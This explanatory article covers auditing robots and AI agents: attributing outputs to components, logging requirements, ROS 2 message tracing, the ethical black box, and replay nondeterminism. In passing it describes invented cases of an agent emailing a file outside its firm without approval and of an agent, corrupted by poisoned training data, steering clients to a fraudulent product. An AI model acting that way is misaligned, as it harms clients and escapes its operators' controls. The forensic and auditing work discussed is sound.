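# Tracing how components, sensors and data shape the output of robots and AI systems

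## Decision systems, their parts and the questions an audit asks

Several parts usually contribute to a decision by a self-driving car, a household robot or a software agent. For example, a camera measures light, a trained model turns the image into a list of objects, and planning code picks a path, all running on a processor of limited speed. A component is any part that an engineer can name and change separately, such as a sensor, model, planner, processor or dataset. After a crash or a wrongly sent email, engineers, accident investigators and regulators want to know what each component contributed. An attribution is a claim that a component contributed a stated amount to an output or failure, and the evidence needed to support one depends heavily on the system's design.

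### Three kinds of system

Suppose a child steps off the kerb in front of a self-driving car. The car's sensors return images and laser range measurements. A perception module groups the measurements into an object, labels it a pedestrian and estimates its position and speed. A prediction module forecasts where the child will be over the next few seconds, a planning module computes a trajectory that stops short of that point, and a control module turns the trajectory into brake and steering commands. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes this chain as the classical driving stack. Autoware is an open-source stack of this type, and its documentation, *Architecture 1.0*, says users can replace a single module, such as the one that estimates the car's location, with their own software if it fits the module's interface. Modular designs still dominate automated driving, although more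 and more of the modules contain learned models, according to *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026).

A robot arm can instead run on a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, a single neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the policy as π(Aₜ | Iₜ, ℓₜ, qₜ), a probability distribution over a short run of future movements A, given the images I, the instruction ℓ and the robot's own state q at time t. The state q comes from proprioception, the robot's sensing of its own joints and gripper. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models*, list its usual contents as joint positions, velocities and torques, the pose of the hand, and the gripper's opening and force. An arm told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer receives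 these inputs and outputs motion commands, and it need not produce a list of objects or a written plan in between.

A system described as a single model may still rely on several, however. Kadam and Parsa also describe hierarchies, in which a high-level model produces an intermediate result, such as a subtask in words or a path drawn on the image, and a separately trained controller carries it out. The policy in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), built at the company Physical Intelligence, has about five billion parameters. At run time it can also take subtask instructions from a second network and pictures of the desired near-future scene from a third, which its developers built from a 14-billion-parameter image model. An auditor can intercept and alter both of those inputs, so it is useful to find out where a policy's inputs come from before treating the robot as a single unit.

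In a language-model agent, a language model chooses an action, calls an outside tool to carry it out, reads the result and chooses again. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, invents a teaching case in which a firm's agent summarizes a folder of documents and sends email through a tool. On 6 March 2026 the agent emails an attachment to a press address after someone clicks a confirmation in its chat window. The components include the model, its instructions, the list of tools, the approval step and the mail gateway. Earlier steps also count as components, because what the agent wrote or read at one step becomes part of its input at the next.

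### Auditability and decomposability

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define auditability as AI systems' capacity to be independently assessed against ethical, legal and technical standards throughout their life. They distinguish it from transparency, the availability of information about a system, and from explainability, which makes the system's workings understandable to people. An auditor can assess an opaque system if they have access to its documentation, data and logs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for authorised parties to be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during a run and afterwards.

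Auditability, in the narrower sense needed to trace a single output, is how well an outsider can establish from records and tests why a system produced that output. Decomposability is how well an investigator can divide the output into the effects of separate components. The two often occur together, but neither requires the other.

If a single network controls a robot arm and its operator saves every camera frame, instruction and joint reading, along with the exact weights and random seed, an outsider can re-run any moment, confirm the movement, and test whether a different instruction or a covered camera would have changed it. This makes the system fairly auditable, but the outsider cannot replace a faulty perception module, because the network has no separate module for perception. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* describes the same difficulty in cars, where a monolithic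 driving network has no explicit description of the scene, only internal numerical features, which makes it hard to debug and validate. The arm's system is still partly decomposable, since the cameras, instruction and training data are separate components, but ordinary component tests cannot isolate parts inside the network.

*Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the ability to pinpoint a malfunctioning module as part of the main advantage of modular pipelines. But an investigator needs the modules' outputs to do this. If a modular car overwrites its list of objects several times a second and saves nothing, an investigator who arrives the next day knows that perception and planning were separate programs but cannot tell which one erred.

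Even when modules are separate programs, their effects may not be separable. Ullrich and colleagues point out that fixed interfaces let engineers verify one module at a time, but that this method reaches its limits as modules become mutually dependent. For example, a self-driving car's forecast of what other drivers will do may depend on the car's own plan, while the plan depends on the forecast. The car can then behave badly even if every value that crosses the interface is permissible.

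### What happened, what would have happened, and who is to blame

Someone who asks "Why did it do that?" about a robot or AI system may want to know what happened, what would have happened under different conditions, or whether a person or company is at fault. Investigations go wrong when investigators mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

An auditor can establish what happened from records, if they exist. In Zhao's case, the mail gateway logged the delivery, and the agent logged a confirmation under a user's account. The firm's policy requires more than a confirmation click. A person must have approved a grant (a permission issued by a separate authorization server) that names the recipient and the attachment. The server's log contains no such grant. If the log is complete, this email disproves the claim that every email with an attachment met the policy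 in March. For another email, the server's log for the relevant hour was lost in a storage migration, so Zhao's verdict is "undecidable". The agent's configuration cannot replace the missing log, because it shows only what the agent could do.

Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened if one part had been different. A log covers only the run that took place, so answering them requires either reasoning from known rules or a new run. Reading the gateway's code is enough to establish that the email would have stayed inside the firm if the gateway had refused every message without a grant. It is harder to establish whether the agent would have picked another recipient if one file had been worded differently. Someone has to run the agent again with the altered file, probably many times, because a language model can respond differently to the same input.

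According to Zhao, even complete records cannot establish what the user understood or intended, or who is legally responsible. Those judgments depend on duties and on what a person could reasonably have foreseen, which experiments on components do not measure. A component can also contribute to harm without being at fault. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, include among possible causes a model that functions faithfully and produces a harmful output without any attack. Similarly, a camera may meet its specification even though replacing it would have prevented a crash. Technical methods can answer the factual and counterfactual questions, within the limits of the records and of the ability to run the system again. They also supply evidence about blame, but a court, a regulator or an employer has to decide who is to blame.

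### Which part, and with what access

*Interpreting AI Systems Through Features, Data, and Model Components* (Zhang, 2025) divides the influences on a model's output into input features, training data and the model's internal components. Robots and agents also have parts outside the model. The examples below are about a warehouse robot that brakes too late for a box, except the last, which is about an email agent.

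| Part | A question an audit may ask | What an answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Software module | Would the robot have stopped had perception reported the box sooner? | Logged inputs and a runnable copy of the later modules |
| Sensor | Did the camera or the laser scanner carry the detection? | Raw sensor logs and a runnable copy |
| Surroundings | Did a wet floor lengthen the stop? | Logs of the conditions, and a simulator or the site itself |
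| Hardware | Did a slow processor delay the brake command? | Timing logs and the same type of processor |
| Model version | Did last week's update change the reaction? | Runnable copies of both versions |
| Training data | Did the model miss the box because it had seen few dark boxes? | Weights and training data |
| Earlier step | Did a wrong summary lead to the wrong recipient? | A trace of all steps, and a runnable copy to restart from the summary |

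A trace is the time-ordered record of what each component received and produced.

Writers on auditing usually classify access by colour, but they do not all define the colours the same way. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), black-box access means sending inputs and seeing outputs, grey-box access adds limited internal information, and white-box access opens the whole model, including its weights. The paper puts training data, source code and documentation in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun count training data as white-box and use grey-box for logs, prompts and tool traces. It is therefore safer to name what the auditor holds: outputs only, logs, a runnable copy, or weights and data. These kinds of access do not form a strict ranking, since an investigator may hold weights without data,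 or logs without the instructions that the operator gave the model.

Researchers differ on how much an audit can rely on outputs alone. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because a system's answers are concrete evidence about it. Casper and colleagues find such access insufficient for a rigorous audit, partly because it keeps auditors from studying components separately. From outside, an auditor cannot tell the model apart from a filter that screens its inputs or outputs. These two claims can both be right. Dehghantanha and Homayoun stress a further problem with auditing past events. The provider may have updated the model without notice, in which case the auditor's queries test a different system from the one that did the harm.

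In their invented running example, three parties have different access to evidence about the same incident, in which a financial firm's agent steers clients toward a fraudulent product and triggers an unauthorized transaction. The model's provider has the weights and training data, and links the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm has logs and can re-run the parts it controls. It finds that a suspect document in the agent's database does not reproduce the behaviour by itself and that the policy checks ran as configured, which supports a medium-confidence finding. The regulator sees only outputs, so it can show a pattern of harm but cannot distinguish a fault in the model from a fault in its inputs. The authors assigned these confidence levels by judgment and did not test them in real investigations. They also warn that methods for linking behaviour to training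 data give indications rather than proof.

Logs exist only where someone arranged to keep them. Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events. The requirement will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Zhao observes that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

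Full access does not guarantee an answer either. *π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence's announcement of its model, describes an attempt to find out where the robot had learned what an air fryer is. The developers had the weights and the data, and after much searching they found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some data from a public robotics dataset. They suspect that general image and text training also contributed.

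### Changing one part: a robot that brakes too late

Suppose the warehouse robot is travelling at 2 metres per second toward a box. The box comes into the camera's view at 3 metres, but the perception system doesn't report it until the robot is 1.2 metres away. The processor takes 0.2 seconds to turn the report into a brake command, while the robot travels another 0.4 metres. The brakes then slow the robot at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 1 more metre to stop (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration). The robot hits the box because it needs 1.4 metres to stop after the report and has only 1.2.

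In an intervention, the auditor changes one component or input, holds the rest fixed and runs the system again. With a processor that needs only 0.05 seconds, the stopping distance falls to 1.1 metres, so the robot halts 10 centimetres short of the box. A substitution is an intervention that replaces a component's output with a corrected or reference one. If the planner receives the box's true position from 3 metres away onward, with the old processor still in place, the robot stops with 1.6 metres to spare.

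Changing either the processor or perception alone prevents the collision, so an investigator who tests only one of them will name that one as the cause. Adding the two effects would count one collision twice. The difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects is called an interaction. One way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, which averages the effect a component's change adds over all possible orders of changing the components.

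An ablation removes a component or blanks it out. If the robot never brakes with its camera feed blanked, the detection depended on the camera. But many robots halt when a sensor goes dead, so the ablation shows how the robot handles a dead camera and very little about what the camera contributed to the original decision. This is less of a problem when blanking parts of the π0.7 policy's prompt, because Ai and colleagues randomly left parts out during training. The network has therefore already been trained on prompts without the picture of the desired scene.

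An investigator can test each of these changes in an open-loop or a closed-loop setting. An open-loop test uses recorded inputs, so the system's outputs do not affect what it senses next. With the corrected box position, such a test would show the brake command arriving 0.9 seconds earlier, but it could not show the robot stopping, because the recorded box keeps approaching at 2 metres per second however hard the software brakes. Showing that requires a closed-loop test, in which the system's outputs change the world and so its next inputs, either in a simulator or with a real robot on a test floor. Using a simulator adds the assumption that the simulated brakes and floor behave like the real ones. In both settings, the investigator should first re-run the unaltered system and measure how often it agrees with the original run, which is its replay fidelity. Otherwise, ordinary variation between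 runs may look like an effect of the change.

The same limit applies to agents as soon as they depart from the recording. If the altered email agent searches for a different file, the old trace contains no result for that search, and the investigator must either let the agent query a live tool or invent a reply.

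## Recording what the system sensed, computed and did

Each of these tests depends on a recording made before the incident. For example, an investigator who gives the warehouse robot's planner a corrected box position also needs the other inputs the planner received at the time. The recorder's designers therefore decide in advance which questions an investigation can answer.

### What to store

The table lists what the warehouse robot would have to store and, for each item, a question an investigator could not answer without it.

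| Record | Question that fails without it |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | Was the box visible in the camera image? |
| Messages between modules | Did perception miss the box, or did the planner ignore perception's report? |
| Timestamps from a common clock | How long after the report did the brake command follow? |
| Calibration | Did the software have the right angle for the camera? |
| Software and model versions | Is the copy in the laboratory the one that ran that day? |
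| Random-number state | Would a re-run make the same random choices? |
| Commands sent | Did the software order full braking? |
| Movements made | Did the wheels slow down as ordered? |

Calibration means the measured position, angle and lens properties of each sensor. It's easy to overlook because it rarely changes. Suppose the robot's camera sits 1 metre above the floor, and the perception software estimates distance from the angle at which the base of the box appears. If a knock has tipped the camera down by one degree, a box 3 metres away will appear about 18 centimetres too far away. The saved images look normal, so an investigator can find the error only by comparing the calibration values in the software with the camera's actual angle.

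Commands and movements need separate records because a robot does not always move as commanded. If a robot kept sliding on a wet floor, a log of its commands would still show full braking. For an email agent, the equivalent records are the full text the model received at each step, the replies from its tools, the approvals, the model version and the settings that control randomness.

### Following a message from sensor to motor

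Many robots run on ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, which is middleware that lets separate programs exchange data. Each program, or node, publishes messages on named channels called topics, and every node that subscribes to a topic receives its messages. When a message arrives, ROS 2 runs a piece of the subscriber's code called a callback. For example, a camera node might publish an image, a perception node might turn it into a list of objects, and other nodes might use the list to plan a path and then turn the path into motor commands.

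To learn which image led to a brake command, an investigator must follow this chain backward. *Message Flow Analysis with Complex Causal Links for Distributed ROS 2 Systems* (Bédard, Lajoie and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that does this from a log of ROS 2's own activity, without adding anything to the messages. The tool first connects each published message to its arrival at every subscriber. ROS 2 delivers the sending time with the message, so the log contains that time at both ends, and the tool uses it and the topic's name to match them.

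Next, the tool has to connect what a node received to what it published. If a node publishes message O while its callback for message I is running on the same thread, the tool infers that I led to O. But many nodes store messages for later. Some use the newest message from each topic whenever a timer fires, while others wait until they have one message from every topic. ROS 2's activity log does not record which stored messages the code used, so the programmer must add a short annotation beforehand that names the node's inputs and outputs. If the annotation is missing or wrong, that part of the chain will be too. The tool also stops tracing at the arrival of messages that give the relative positions of the robot's parts and sensors, so an error in the camera's position could affect a command without appearing in the command's traced history.

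Bédard and colleagues tested the tool on a synthetic workload with the same layout as Autoware, spread over two computers, with dummy computation in place of real driving calculations. One message from a laser scanner led to three separate vehicle commands, because nodes along the way had stored and reused it. The commands arrived between 370 and 571 milliseconds after the scan. The trace also showed two nodes waiting for each other because they shared a single thread. Adding a second thread cut the shortest delay from 370 to 298 milliseconds. At 2 metres per second, the warehouse robot travels about 14 centimetres in those 72 milliseconds. An investigator who examined only the perception and planning code would have missed this saving.

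A trace of this type shows when messages moved and when callbacks ran. It doesn't replace a recording of the messages' contents, which ROS 2 users can make with a separate tool, rosbag2.

Clock errors can make the order of events misleading. Suppose perception runs on one computer and the brakes on another, whose clock is 0.3 seconds slow. Perception reports the box at 10.0 seconds, and the brake command follows 0.2 seconds later. The second computer stamps it 9.9 seconds, so the robot seems to have braked before it detected anything. If the clock were 0.3 seconds fast, the delay would look like half a second, and an investigator would blame the processor. Messages can still be matched by their sending time, because both computers log the same number, but every measured delay between the computers is wrong. *Analyze, Debug, Optimize* (2022), which covers the tracing of robot perception and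 mapping, therefore calls for synchronizing the logs of all computers before analysing them together. Bédard and colleagues do this by comparing records of the network packets sent between the machines. The computers can also set their clocks over the network while running. Neither method is exact, so an investigator who reports a delay should also report the likely clock error.

A busy node may also drop old messages before it processes them, depending on its settings. The publisher's log then shows that perception reported the box, although the planner never used the report. An investigator with only this log may conclude that the planner mishandled the report, when the fault was an overloaded processor or a queue that was too short. To find this out, the investigator also needs a record from the receiving end.

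### How much a recorder can keep

Storing everything is expensive, mainly because of cameras. An uncompressed high-definition colour image has 1,920 × 1,080 pixels at 3 bytes each. At 30 frames per second, one camera produces

1,920 × 1,080 × 3 × 30 = 186,624,000 bytes per second,

or about 187 megabytes. That comes to 672 gigabytes an hour and 5.4 terabytes in an eight-hour shift, so a robot with four such cameras would produce more than 21 terabytes per shift. A window of 14 seconds from one camera takes only 2.6 gigabytes.

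For this reason, many recorders write into a fixed amount of memory and overwrite the oldest data, and some save a permanent copy of the last few seconds when a trigger, such as a collision, occurs. Designers can also store fewer frames, compress them, or keep only a summary, such as the list of objects the perception system detected. Each of these choices limits what an investigator can learn. A short window may begin after the error that led to the crash. Most video compression changes pixel values slightly, so a network that narrowly failed to detect the box in the original image might detect it in the compressed copy. If the robot saves only the list of objects, nobody can later check whether the list was right.

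### The ethical black box

In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka proposed equipping robots and autonomous systems with an equivalent of the aircraft flight recorder, which would continuously record sensor data and relevant internal states. They argued that investigators would need the recorder to find out how and why a robot had caused an accident, and that the public was unlikely to trust robots without one. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) took up the idea, but left open which data to record, how often, over what period and how to protect privacy.

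A first draft standard followed five years later. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, define the recorder as a system that securely stores dated and timed operational data from a social robot, meaning one designed to interact with people. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording cannot affect the robot's behaviour. The draft has three types of record:

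- One Meta Data record identifies the robot, its manufacturer, the recorder's own version and a responsible person.
- One Data Data record works as an index. It gives the number of stored records and the dates and times of the oldest and newest.
- Many Robot Data records hold what happened. They have fields for sensor readings, camera frames, sound clips, typed or spoken commands, the robot's replies and the battery level. There are separate fields for the position that the software demanded of each motor and the position the motor reached. Another field holds a numeric code for the robot's decision, along with an optional reason in words, such as "obstacle detected".

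When the memory is full, the next Robot Data record replaces the oldest.

The draft would help most with questions about commands and movements, since it separates the two. It also has a field for the robot's own clock, in case it differs from the recorder's. But every field for sensors, motors and decisions is optional, so a recorder could meet the standard while storing almost nothing about the robot's surroundings. The robot's version number is optional too. The draft has no dedicated fields for the version of a learned model, calibration, random-number state or messages between modules. Manufacturers could put these in the fields the draft leaves free for their own use, but an investigator could not count on finding them. The recorded reason for a decision is only what the programmers chose to have the robot write down. If that reason is "obstacle detected", the investigator still has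 to test whether the robot would have turned without the obstacle.

The suggested recording rates are also too slow to explain a collision involving a machine that moves at walking speed or faster. By default, the recorder stores motor positions and short-range sensor readings every 2 seconds and a camera image every 10 seconds or less often. In the warehouse collision, the box comes into view 3 metres ahead and the robot hits it about 1.65 seconds later, so the whole event could fall between two records. One image every 10 seconds needs 300 times less storage than full video at 30 frames per second, which may be a fair trade for a slow robot that chats with visitors.

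The draft's worked example contains a timing error. A user's command to run has the same timestamp as an earlier command to halt, 08:40:27.1, although it appears between records from 08:40:38 and 08:40:40. This is presumably a copying mistake, but in a real log the same discrepancy could mean a faulty clock, a delayed write or an altered record. The draft's checksum, a short number computed from the record's contents, would detect accidental damage but not a deliberate change, because the draft specifies a non-cryptographic method and anyone who edited a record could compute a new checksum.

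Evidence that such recorders help investigators is still thin. In Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), Winfield writes that his project had built and tested model recorders for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO. He calls the draft incomplete because it covers only the data and their format, and he promises further versions. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) describes a plan for a more demanding trial but reports no results. An actor plays an 85-year-old woman who has collapsed at home near her assistance robot. People playing a neighbour and a paramedic find her and write down what they saw. Outside investigators then have one day to work out what happened from these statements and the recorder's data. Because the researchers stage the accident, they could compare the investigators' account with what actually happened.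 A second team without the recorder's data would show how much the data helped.

### Recording duties in law

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body that writes technical rules for vehicles, adopted rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. The rules require vehicles to have a data storage system for automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. There are two parallel texts, under treaties from 1958 and 1998. China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were among those that voted for the 1998 version, according to *ADS* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The 1958 version, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. UN News expected it to take effect in roughly a month, but under the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), governments have six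 months from 30 July to object. It will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object.

The drafters took the recording requirements from an earlier guidance document. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, the car stores a time-stamped entry when automated driving switches on or off, when the car leaves the conditions the system was designed for, and when the system starts a fallback response. A trigger such as a collision also makes the car save a series of measurements over time, including its motion and sensor information.

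Until spring 2026, it was unsettled whether that series had to include images. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the expert group on data recorders agreed in April to make images mandatory from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it. An amendment in May removed the square brackets around the relevant paragraphs and added the word "Mandatory" to a table in the same annex. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reports that the responsible working party adopted this amendment and that its changes went into the final June text. These steps suggest that the final text requires images, but the summaries do not quote the final table.

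With these records, an investigator could establish whether the system or a person was driving. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, adds that the data would show whether the system followed the correct fallback procedure. The images would help establish whether a pedestrian was visible. At 54 kilometres per hour (15 metres per second), a vehicle travels 105 metres in the 7 seconds before a crash. A record of those 7 seconds is enough to investigate most cases of late braking, but not a wrong turn a minute earlier.

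The records reveal much less about what happened inside the software. If the images show a child at the kerb and the car did not brake, the investigator still needs to know whether perception missed the child, prediction forecast that the child would stay put, or planning chose a bad path. Perception's output may be partly covered. GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026) notes that the expert group approved definitions of "detected objects" in February, but the final text may not require a list of them. The published summaries mention no duty to store predicted movements, rejected paths or other messages between modules. The group has left near misses for a second phase of work, so a car that swerves at the last moment and hits nothing may leave no images to study.

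**Machinery.** Warehouse robots and industrial arms come under the EU's new Machinery Regulation. *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by the EU's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), explains that the Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, covers autonomous mobile machinery and excludes motor vehicles. Annex III of the Regulation contains two logging duties. Machinery must be able to keep a log of interventions and of the safety software versions uploaded after sale, for five years after each upload. If machinery has self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy, its software-based safety systems must also allow data on their safety-related decisions to be recorded and kept for one year after collection.

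The version log shows which safety software was running on a given day, information that is optional in the ethical black box. The decision log might show whether the warehouse robot's collision-avoidance function ordered a stop. But Annex III does not specify which data make up a decision, so a manufacturer might store the order and its time without the image or list of objects that led to it. The logging duties apply to safety software, so a fault in ordinary route planning could go unrecorded even if it sent the robot into a crowded aisle. Both logs exist solely to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so these provisions do not give an injured worker a right to see them.

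Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems, is broader and less specific. Logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after sale and let the user oversee the system's operation. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. An investigator could use these records to trace a false match. For a system that ranks job applicants, the provider chooses which events to log, so a log of inputs and final scores might comply even if it omits every intermediate result.

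The 2026 Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, set the start dates for these duties. How the amended Act treats machinery determines whether the later date, August 2028, matters to a robot's manufacturer. Either way, the Machinery Regulation's own logging duties start in January 2027.

### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

Manufacturers object to the burden of recording. According to GlobalAutoRegs, industry opposed a rate of 10 samples per second for conventional crash recorders, while regulators wanted it for reconstructing accidents. The expert group chose 10 over 2. At 15 metres per second, a car travels 1.5 metres between samples at the higher rate and 7.5 metres at the lower one. Measurements such as speed and braking add very little data at the higher rate, so storage alone is a weak reason to oppose it. Storage is a much stronger objection to recording raw video continuously, and the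 usual solution is to save video only around a trigger.

That reply depends on good triggers. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), two industry associations, OICA and CLEPA, argue that some triggers for lorries and buses are unreliable signs of a crash. They consider the sudden-deceleration trigger too sensitive for storing data over several months. Hard braking is common in ordinary driving, and if memory is limited, records of harmless stops could overwrite the record of a crash. The associations propose using a detected collision, together with either airbag deployment or a new independent trigger. This would reduce false alarms but record fewer of the near misses that safety engineers want to study.

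Privacy is a more serious objection, because cameras and microphones record people who never agreed to it. Winkle and colleagues expect investigators to want video, voice recordings and data on the user's position from an elderly woman's home, which would amount to a detailed record of her private life. Some rules protect privacy by excluding data. The UN regulation on conventional crash recorders, in the text published by EUR-Lex, excludes the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the event. These exclusions make the record harder to link to a person, but also harder to match with traffic camera footage or a phone log.

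Short recording windows and limits on access protect privacy with less harm to an investigation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes this approach for automated cars, where the car keeps timestamps and data-protection rules restrict who may see them on its display. The approach works only if those restrictions hold. Continuous recording in a home would need stricter restrictions than 14 seconds of video from a public road.

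The case for recording is also stronger when nobody is driving. SAE International's engineering standard *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) notes that after a collision the automated system may be the only witness. If its data are missing, a pedestrian who was hit may have no way to challenge the manufacturer's account.

Trade secrecy matters most for the messages between modules. A company can hand over its car's speed and brake pressure without revealing much about its software. A competitor would learn far more from thousands of perception outputs and rejected paths matched to camera images, and could even use them to train a rival system. The guidance for automated cars requires recorded data to be retrievable through a publicly available standard, but this helps only with data that the car has to record.

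However, secrecy justifies limiting who sees these messages, not failing to store them. A manufacturer could encrypt them and give access only to an accident investigator bound by confidentiality. It could also deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of each recording with a regulator soon after an incident, so the investigator could later check that nobody had changed the file. The fingerprint would reveal nothing useful about the software, but it could not show that the recording was complete when the company made it. The investigator would still have to compare the recording with other evidence, such as traffic camera footage or a second vehicle's log.

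## Replaying a recorded decision and checking that the replay is faithful

With a good recording, an investigator can run the system again and change one part of it. To replay the warehouse robot's collision, they would work in this order:

1. Restore the system to a moment before the collision, such as when the box came into view. This means loading the same software and model versions, the recorded inputs and the internal state, which is everything the programs held in memory at that moment.
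2. Run it without changing anything.
3. Compare the new run with the original trace.
4. If the two agree closely enough, change one component and run it again.

The investigator should decide what counts as close enough before step 2, because it is tempting to relax the standard after seeing the result.

The unchanged run is the control for every later test. Suppose the investigator skips it, installs the faster processor and sees the robot stop short of the box. The processor may be the reason, but the robot might have stopped with the old one too if the restored software has the correct camera angle and the original had a wrong one. Chance can also mislead the investigator. If the unchanged robot avoids the box in 4 of 10 replays, and avoids it in 5 of 10 with the faster processor, the test provides almost no evidence about the processor.

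Some tools that offer "replay" return the model's stored responses instead of running the model. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, distinguishes this from re-execution, where a live model receives the recorded inputs. Stored responses always match the original, so the match is no evidence that the investigator has restored the model correctly.

### Why an unchanged run can differ from the original

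**Order of addition.** Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation. If a computer keeps three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. A neural network adds very long lists of numbers, so a different order shifts its outputs slightly. The shift rarely matters unless two options are nearly tied. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one changed token can alter everything after it.

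In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four language models on 12 combinations of graphics processor type, number of processors and batch size. The models always output the most likely token, which in theory removes all randomness. Across the 12 set-ups, the standard deviation of one model's accuracy on a mathematics competition was still 9.15 percentage points in a common 16-bit number format, but zero in a 32-bit format. At the point where two of the answers diverged, the probabilities in one set-up were 46.65% for "have" and 46.64% for "know".

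Yuan and colleagues attribute the changes in the order of addition to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) disputes this common explanation. It argues that the operations used to run a language model normally add numbers in a fixed order for a given batch size. But a shared server processes several customers' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch keeps changing, which changes the order. Yuan and colleagues varied the hardware and batch size but not the timing of threads, so their results don't settle the disagreement.

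An experiment by Thinking Machines supports its explanation. The company sent one model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, again choosing the most likely token at each step, and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After engineers rewrote the operations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 responses were identical. The change slowed processing. In a separate test on a smaller model, a batch of requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

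In a mixture-of-experts model, only some parts of the network process each token, and *DiFR* (2025) explains that the choice of parts can depend on the other requests in the batch. An investigator who replays the email agent through its provider's server cannot recreate the other customers' requests from 6 March.

Differences in thread and message timing can make a robot's software behave differently from one run to the next, even if every calculation is exact. *One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a planner that computes a command every 20 milliseconds from an object detector's latest results. In one run, the detector finishes with image 3 just before the planner starts at 40 milliseconds. In another, it finishes just after, so the planner uses the results from image 2. The command may differ even though the code and camera images are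 the same.

In *RSLCPP*, Sagmeister, Weinmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether replaying the same recording gives the same result each time. They replayed laser scans from one drive through ROS 2 and a program that estimates the vehicle's position, 100 times on each of several processors. The position error was identical in every run on one processor but varied between runs on two others. A fourth processor was too slow to keep up with the scans, and the estimate failed altogether. The researchers then ran all the nodes in a single process and advanced the simulated clock only after every waiting callback had finished. With these changes, every run on every processor gave the same result.

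But a repeatable replay can still differ from the original run. If the warehouse robot braked late because its processor fell behind, a replay that waits for every callback to finish won't reproduce the fault, because it gives the processor unlimited time. Sagmeister and colleagues' software can delay messages by a set amount, so an investigator could use it to reproduce the delays recorded in the trace.

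**Random streams.** Programs usually make random choices by drawing numbers from a stream, a long sequence that a formula computes from a starting value called the seed. The same seed always produces the same sequence, but the next choice also depends on the program's position in that sequence. An investigator who restores only the seed therefore restarts from the first number.

A replay can differ from the original run if some of the original state is missing. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-ran the recorded code from 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone, email, payment and other apps. With the settings declared for the original runs, 42 replays matched the recordings in printed text, database changes and test results. When the researchers also reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 matched. They do not claim that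 the original software reset the generator this way.

The gap of 26 runs mostly reflected differences in printed text about when logins expired. When Liu and Lu compared only the databases and test results, 66 runs matched with the declared settings and 70 with the resets. The databases differed in the remaining four cases. When they compared test results alone, the gap was zero. Saying that a run "replayed successfully" therefore means little unless the investigator specifies what they compared.

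Even the strictest comparison missed a difference in login credentials. One run passed it under both methods, although the declared settings had produced 20 different credentials and the resets had produced the same one 20 times. Liu and Lu added a short program that logged out of the current session and then tried the first credential again. That credential still worked in the version with 20 different credentials. In the other version, logging out had cancelled it because the first and last credentials were the same. AppWorld kept its list of cancelled credentials in memory, so comparing databases could not reveal it.

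### The snapshot experiment

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) tests what happens when a snapshot omits the position of a random stream. The researchers used a benchmark for tool-using agents, with a fixed script in place of a language model. Each tool call failed at random, with a probability of 0.05 or 0.20. They saved snapshots at 24 points, restored them and compared what followed with the live run. In every case, the restored data had the same hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents) as the saved data. The table shows how many of the 24 states led to different continuations when each state had its own seed.

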